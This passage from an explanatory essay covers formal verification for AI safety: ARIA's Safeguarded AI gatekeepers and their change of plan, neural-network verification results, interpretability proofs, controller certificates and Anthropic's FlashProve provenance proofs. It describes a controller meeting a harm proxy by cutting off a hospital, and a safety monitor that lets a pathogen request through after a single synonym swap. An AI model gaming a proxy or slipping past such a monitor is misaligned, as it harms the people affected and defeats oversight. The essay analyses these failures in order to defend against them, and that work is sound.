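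They also argue that if AI systems become able to carry out complicated plans that threaten humanity, accurate predictions about the world must be possible. But a hostile system needs accurate predictions only about its own plan, while a world model has to cover every action that the gatekeeper might approve. The system's knowledge could also be in a form that people can't audit. The paper expresses doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, and suggests allowing for a set of possible behaviours instead. The larger that set is, the more often the gatekeeper will reject harmless actions.

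Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires writing them down. A company that relies on testing assumes that customers will use the system much as the testers did, but may never say so. World models are worth building even where they can't support a guarantee, because they let regulators and outside experts dispute a particular assumption, such as the independence of failures in the grid example.

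### Who counts as harmed

A precise world model is of no use without a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues offer one based on causes. Each outcome *o* has a utility *u*(*o*) between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default utility *d*, which represents what a person could normally expect. An action that leads to *o* causes harm if

*u*(*o*) < *d*, and another action would have led to an outcome *o*′ with *u*(*o*′) > *u*(*o*).

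Suppose a grid controller has to cut off one of two districts for an hour to prevent a regional blackout. For the residents it cuts off, the utility is 0.6 and the default is 0.9 (again invented numbers). They would have kept their 0.9 if the controller had chosen the other district, so the action harms them, but the other choice would have harmed the other residents. A rule against harming anybody would forbid both options, so the specification has to weigh one group's loss against the other's. This is a political decision, and ARIA's programme has funded social scientists to study how the people affected could make it.

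A system can also stay within a limit on a measurable substitute for harm and still cause harm. If the specification limits only how many customers lose power, a controller may cut off a hospital because it counts as one customer. The more plans a system can search through, the more likely it is to find one that satisfies the measure but defeats its purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this danger and describe their definition of harm as only a starting point.

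One proposal is to make the problem easier by specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of each part. Nobody can define in logic what a car's camera should recognise as a pedestrian, but engineers can define what it means for the car not to hit anything. Proving that the car meets this definition still requires a model of how often the camera is wrong.

### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA set up Safeguarded AI to find out whether gatekeepers could overcome such objections in practice. The programme's budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In the original thesis, Dalrymple called for a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as balancing a power grid, where the AI system would have to perform better and more robustly than existing methods. Dalrymple aimed to refute three claims: that nobody can specify safety in the real world, that an AI system with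 such guarantees could not compete, and that nobody would use it.

The programme also had a political aim. In Dalrymple's simplified game-theoretic model, countries or companies competing to build powerful AI could rationally agree to use it only with quantitative guarantees if the necessary research took less than 15 years and the safe systems provided more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. He assumed the prevailing expectation was 30 years and 3%, and wanted the demonstration to change it to about 13 years and 6%. All these figures are assumptions of his model.

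In November 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to pay a dedicated team to train specialised models for this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities he needed would probably arrive anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of the applicants. ARIA later also cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications, though first-round projects could continue. Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann succeeded him as director.

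The new thesis of May 2026, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, gives two reasons for the new direction. AI had progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million meant for specialised training to the programme's tools. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. The technical areas (TAs) have new numbers, and "TA2" now means something different from what it meant in 2024:

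| 2024 thesis | May 2026 thesis |
|---|---|
| TA1, Scaffolding: languages and tools for world models, specifications and proofs | TA1, Tooling: the same area with a wider scope and more money |
| TA2, Machine Learning: specialised models and verifiable controllers | Cancelled |
| TA3, Applications: gatekeepers for physical systems | TA2, Applications: cybersecurity first |

The tools are for large groups of AI agents. Each agent would work on its own copy of a planned database, which can refuse a new entry unless it comes with a valid proof. Other tools would help people find hidden assumptions and review specifications. Ammann also lists a problem that Dickson had raised: someone who receives a proof needs a good reason to believe that it describes the system in front of them. A buyer can check the logic of a proof about a DNA synthesizer, but can't easily check that the machine is wired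 as the proof describes.

ARIA invited proposals until 1 July 2026 from teams that would build and verify security-critical components and from teams that would attack them. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet. ARIA cites HACMS as evidence that verified software can withstand attackers. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later goals.

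ARIA cancelled the main demonstrations in physical systems before they began, so the change of plan doesn't show that gatekeepers fail. The demonstrations produced no evidence about whether a world model of a power grid can be good enough, and neither of Ammann's two reasons concerns that question. Faster progress in AI supports one part of the original plan, because general models now find proofs without the special training that Dalrymple had thought necessary. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would probably help with proofs. His doubts were about modelling and specification, and the programme has not yet settled them.

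The change does show that the people running the programme lost confidence in its political aim. Gatekeepers can reduce the danger from AI in general only if almost everyone who runs a powerful system uses one. ARIA had hypothesised that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but says the pace of progress falsified this. Once anyone can run such a model, a gatekeeper on one power grid limits the AI system that controls the grid, but not an attacker's system elsewhere. Verified software protects its owner without anyone else's agreement, so it is a sensible choice if agreement is unlikely.

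ARIA has therefore moved its funding towards systems with much simpler world models. A firewall, for example, handles messages in known formats on a machine with published rules, and its specification doesn't need a definition of harm. Dalrymple gives different reasons for the choice, saying that the programme has to make an impact sooner and that results come faster in information technology. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes using AI to produce verified software but says that this can't substitute for work on AI safety. A verified firewall can keep an AI system out of a water company's network, but it doesn't limit what the system does with access that an employee has given it.

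## Verifying neural networks and the software that runs them

A proof about a neural network can cover the network's behaviour (for example, that a controller never steers too sharply), the software that carries out its arithmetic, or the provenance of an output, meaning which model produced it. These need separate proofs, because software that does the arithmetic correctly may still be running a dangerous model, and errors in the software can make a safe model's results wrong.

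### Bounds for a tiny network

A neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. The most common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Take the neuron ReLU(2*x* − 1), and suppose that *x* can be anything between 0.4 and 0.6. *Bound propagation* carries this range through the calculation:

0.4 ≤ *x* ≤ 0.6,
−0.2 ≤ 2*x* − 1 ≤ 0.2,
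0 ≤ ReLU(2*x* − 1) ≤ 0.2.

These three lines prove a limit for infinitely many inputs. With more neurons, the limits become less exact. A second neuron, ReLU(−*h*) with *h* = 2*x* − 1, would also lie between 0 and 0.2. Adding the two ranges gives an upper limit of 0.4 for the sum. But the neurons are never both positive, so the sum is |*h*|, which is at most 0.2. The calculated limit is valid but twice as high as necessary, because the calculation treats the neurons as independent.

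Suppose the network then doubles the sum, subtracts 0.2, and repeats the procedure in every layer. The true value stays between −0.2 and 0.2. The calculated range doubles in width with each layer, from 0.4 to 0.8 to 1.6, and is more than 400,000 wide after 20 layers. A tool that relied on this range could not prove that the output stays below 1, even though it does.

Better tools keep track of how the neurons depend on each other. For *h* between −0.2 and 0.2,

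ReLU(*h*) ≤ (*h* + 0.2)/2 and ReLU(−*h*) ≤ (0.2 − *h*)/2.

When these limits are added, *h* cancels and the result is exactly 0.2. Some tools use *zonotopes*, geometric shapes that record such dependencies. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that zonotopes represent multiplication by weights and addition exactly. Only the activation function needs an approximation, which must contain every true output.

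A tool can also split the problem. If it handles *x* below 0.5 and *x* above 0.5 separately, only one of the two neurons is active in each half, and simple ranges are exact again. But in this example, each further layer doubles the number of pieces, so there are about a million after 20 layers. The leading tools combine linear limits with splitting and process many pieces at once on graphics processors.

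### What the 2026 competition could verify

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. Eleven teams took part in July 2026, up from eight in the 2025 edition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool solves the task by proving the property or finding an input that violates it.

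Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 tasks and found a violation in 1,182. Some of its results show how difficulty varies:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Turn advice follows set rules for whole ranges of positions | 186 of 186 |
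| Prediction of power flow in a grid | 4,000–680,000 | Violations of physical limits stay within a tolerance | 68 of 69 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small changes to the pixels don't change the label | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to the pixels don't change the label | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixels don't change the label | 18 of 18 |

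When researchers first verified the aircraft networks, some tasks took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve every task within a 116-second time limit.

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. α,β-CROWN proved all of VGG16's properties, even though VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, combine their inputs in more complicated ways, and the transformer benchmark's designers had removed images that were easy to verify. Another tool, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200 transformer properties, but the designers had also removed most images with known violations, so this benchmark can't reveal whether such a claim is false. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks, so 123 is the safer figure.

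Language models are far larger than VGG16. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has about 400 billion parameters, nearly 3,000 times as many. The properties are also harder to extend to text, because they concern only small changes to a given picture, while a useful guarantee about a chatbot would have to cover everything people might type. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier with access only to a model's outputs may have to try every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts. The paper concludes that verification is feasible only when a logical rule or grammar describes the permitted inputs.

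### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Knowing which algorithm a network has learned could reduce the work of verifying it. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reconstruct that algorithm from the weights. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tested whether such explanations lead to shorter proofs. The researchers trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models learned to give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and then to copy the number that received the most attention.

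The model has 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, few enough to test them all. Doing so took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and showed an average accuracy of 99.92%. A second proof used knowledge of how the model's parts work together, so it required checking only sequences with at most three different numbers. It took about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3%. Using more of this knowledge reduced the work to 2²¹ operations but lowered the guarantee to 70.2%.

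The guarantees became weaker because the explanation left small parts of the weights unexplained, and a proof must cover the worst possible combination of them. If a hundred unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.01 with random signs, they usually add up to about 0.1, but the proof has to allow for 1. Gross and colleagues consider this accumulation a key obstacle because larger models have many more such terms.

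Later work has applied verification to parts of real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests claims about what individual attention heads do in GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. In the second layer, a standard linear method certified only 0.2% of 480 claims, while the paper's own method certified 47.9% for very small changes to the input. Ordinary bounds can therefore become useless as early as the second layer.

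*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines the replacement networks that researchers use to interpret language models. A replacement network imitates one part of the model and represents its activity as features that people can label. In one example, a request about growing a pathogen activates features for dangerous cultures of microbes. After one word is replaced with a synonym, the strongest features are about workplace culture, so a safety monitor that relied on these features would let the request through.

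To measure this problem, Ladner and Althoff prove limits on the difference between GPT-2 and its replacement networks. Let *R* be a replacement network that reconstructs the model's internal values *H* at one layer. They look for the smallest δ they can prove such that

|*H* − *R*(*H*)| ≤ δ in every component, for every *H* in a given set.

Training with verification in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90% in one layer, but even then only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest when the wording changed. The replacement network was only part of the cause, since GPT-2 itself predicted a different next token for 21% of the smallest wording changes. Each layer had to be checked separately because the verifiers could not yet handle the full model.

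### Certificates for controllers

Controllers are a better target than language models because they often have few inputs and a clear goal. A certificate can prove that a controller reaches its goal without simulating every possible run. Take a system whose state *x* is halved at every step, and let *V*(*x*) = *x*². After one step,

*V*(*x*/2) = *x*²/4 = *V*(*x*)/4.

*V* is positive everywhere except at zero, and it falls to a quarter of its value at each step. The state therefore approaches zero from any starting point, which proves that the system is stable. A function like *V* is called a Lyapunov function.

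For a neural controller, developers can train a second network to serve as *V*. Suppose that a machine's state would double at each step without control, so that

next *x* = 2*x* + *u*,

where *u* is the push from a motor. The controller has learned to choose *u* = −1.5*x*, which again halves the state, but the motor can't push harder than 3 in either direction. The developers can look for a certificate as follows:

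1. They train *V* on sample states, with a penalty wherever *V* is not positive or fails to decrease.
2. They combine the controller, a model of the machine and *V* into one network that computes *V*(next *x*) − *V*(*x*).
3. A verifier tries to prove that this difference is negative everywhere in a chosen region, apart from a small area around zero.
4. If the verifier finds a violation, they add that state to the training data or choose a smaller region, and repeat the check.

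If *V* is again *x*² and the region extends to 4, the verifier can find a violation at *x* = 3.5. The motor pushes with its full strength of −3, but the next state is 4, and *V* rises from 12.25 to 16. More training can't help, because the motor is too weak. The certificate is valid for states between −3 and 3, where *V* always decreases, so the system stays in this range and approaches zero.

The competition included certificates of this kind for a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions. Two tools solved all 80 tasks, proving 68 and finding violations in the other 12. Another benchmark used safety certificates, which describe a set of safe states that the controller never leaves. The best tools proved six of these and found violations in the other six. Ladner and colleagues explain that the benchmark supplies certificates from both before and after fine-tuning, so an even split would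 be expected if the fine-tuning worked.

These networks are tiny. The one for the drone has 275 parameters, and the safety certificates have up to about 4,000. Another small neural network approximates the drone's physics. The proof guarantees stability for that approximate model, so engineers would still have to show that the model is close enough to the real drone.

### The software that does the arithmetic

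Most network verifiers calculate with real numbers, just as Bentley's proof of binary search used whole numbers of unlimited size. Computers round their results. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the exact answer. The order of a calculation therefore matters:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0,
(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

Graphics processors add numbers in whatever order is fastest. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change that order. The same model can therefore give slightly different results for the same prompt.

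This caused trouble in the competition, because an input may violate a property when the network runs on a computer but not in exact arithmetic, or the reverse. The organisers now check every reported violation on a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running networks. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported it keeps its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on how the software rounds. PyRAT, which came third, does account for rounding in its proofs when it runs on an ordinary processor.

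To connect a proof about a network to the program that runs it, someone has to specify the program's numerical routines. One option is to require exactly the same bits as a simple reference program, but this rules out the reordering that makes fast routines fast. Another is to limit the error. For a sum of *n* products *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, a standard result says that

|computed − exact| ≤ *nu*/(1 − *nu*) · (|*w*₁*x*₁| + … + |*w*ₙ*x*ₙ|),

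where *u* is the largest relative error of one rounding, *nu* is less than 1, and no number is too large or too small for the format. The limit holds for any order of addition. For 4,096 products in 32-bit arithmetic, *u* is 2⁻²⁴ and the error is at most about 0.024% of the sum on the right. If the program added the products in a 16-bit format with *u* = 2⁻¹¹, *nu* would be 2 and the formula would give no limit at all.

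The two proofs can then be combined. If a network's output is at most 0.2 in exact arithmetic and the safety limit is 0.25, the software's output can differ from the exact result by up to 0.05 without exceeding the limit. *Quantization*, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, adds another error, which the zonotope methods described above can also bound.

Much of the remaining software is ordinary code that reads model files, divides text into tokens and keeps users' data apart. Developers could prove that a damaged model file never causes a write outside the permitted memory, or that converting text to tokens and back returns the original, much like the theorem for lean-zip. It would also be useful to prove that one user's request never affects another's answer, but this isn't true on a server where the number of requests changes the rounding. Developers would first have to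 keep the order of additions the same regardless of the number of requests.

The verifiers are complicated programs too. Vibecheck, which came second and solved 3,108 tasks without a penalty, was written mostly by Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code over two months. NeuralSAT, by contrast, received 94 penalties for wrong answers or invalid counterexamples, and even the winner received one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden violations. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Users could then trust an AI-written verifier for the same reason they can trust an AI-written Lean proof.

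### FlashProve and the origin of an answer

A customer who pays for one model can't tell from the reply whether the provider used a cheaper one. An outside evaluator also can't be sure that the public is getting the model the evaluator tested. FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic released on 2 November 2026, uses cryptography to address this problem.

The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights that doesn't reveal them. For a prompt *p* and a reply *r*, it then produces a proof of the statement

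the weights *w* match the commitment, and the model with weights *w* produces *r* from *p*.

Anyone with the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof can check this without running the model. A classic shortcut for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, shows how checking can be cheaper than calculating. Suppose someone claims that *C* is the product of two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B*. Multiplying them in the usual way takes about *n*³ multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers *v* and test whether

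*A*(*Bv*) = *Cv*.

This takes about 3*n*² multiplications, or 50 million instead of 69 billion for *n* = 4,096. If the random numbers come from a large enough range, a wrong *C* almost certainly fails the test. FlashProve's method is more elaborate, partly because it must keep the weights secret.

The shortcut relies on exact arithmetic, since rounding could make the two sides differ even when *C* is right. FlashProve likewise covers a version of the model that calculates with integers. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) and Help Net Security report these figures:

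| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed of producing proofs on one H100 graphics processor | About 110 tokens per second |
| Preparation | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | About 19 MB |
| Time to check it without a graphics processor | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Extra cost | About 70 to 95 times the graphics-processor time of ordinary processing |

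According to Anthropic, an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would take about nine seconds. ENTER.CO's article *FlashProve* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude made the improvements by finding new ways to apply known cryptographic tools.

The extra cost is still too high for every request, but random checks could be affordable. If a provider had to prove one request in a thousand, the extra cost would be about 7% to 9.5%. Suppose it secretly used another model for 1% of requests. With 300 random checks, the chance of missing this would be

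0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%,

provided that it had to commit to its replies before learning which ones would be checked.

The prototype also handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than many real conversations contain. It works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use part of the network for each token, and the model must choose its tokens without randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated with ordinary, rounded arithmetic matched the integer model's first choice at every token. Providers would therefore have to change how they run their models or accept a looser check that gives weaker assurance. Anthropic also warns that the time it takes to produce a proof could reveal information about the weights.

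FlashProve doesn't show that a reply is true or safe. If the model recommends a fatal dose of a drug, the proof is as valid as it would be for a correct dose, because the statement being proved contains no condition on what *r* means. FlashProve can still make other evidence more useful. *AViD Workshop 2026* explains that such methods could show an auditor whether the running model is the one that evaluators tested or a modified version to which their results no longer apply.

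### Where the specification is missing

The software around a model could be rebuilt with proofs much as other programs can, because people can specify what a file reader or a matrix multiplication should do. Fast routines for graphics processors would take a lot of work to verify, and the proofs would also depend on an accurate description of the processor. Small controllers might be verifiable when engineers have a good description of the machine being controlled. For a large language model, the effort is only part of the problem, because any proof would also need a statement of what counts as a good answer.

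A benchmark from the competition illustrates the difficulty. Its designers wanted a small network to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, so that the chatbot could answer honestly. They took example questions, generated variations with typing errors and different words and phrasing, and used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. For each question, they drew the smallest box around the numbers for all its variations. The property to verify is that the network recognises every point in the box as such a question. A second set of tasks did the same for medical queries.

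The networks have only about 4,000 parameters, and two tools solved all 1,080 tasks within 20 seconds per task. They proved the property in 418 cases and found a violation in 662. Computing time is clearly no obstacle here, but it is uncertain what the results mean for users. A violation may lie at a point in the box that corresponds to no sentence, and a real user's phrasing of the question may fall outside the box. The proof also starts from the 30 numbers, so it doesn't cover the model that produces them.

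The designers could add more variations of the question, but they can't list every way to ask it. A verified program could replace Tegmark's network for adding numbers because addition has an exact definition. For a chatbot, developers can still verify a narrower part, such as a program that limits which files the chatbot may open, without defining a good answer.
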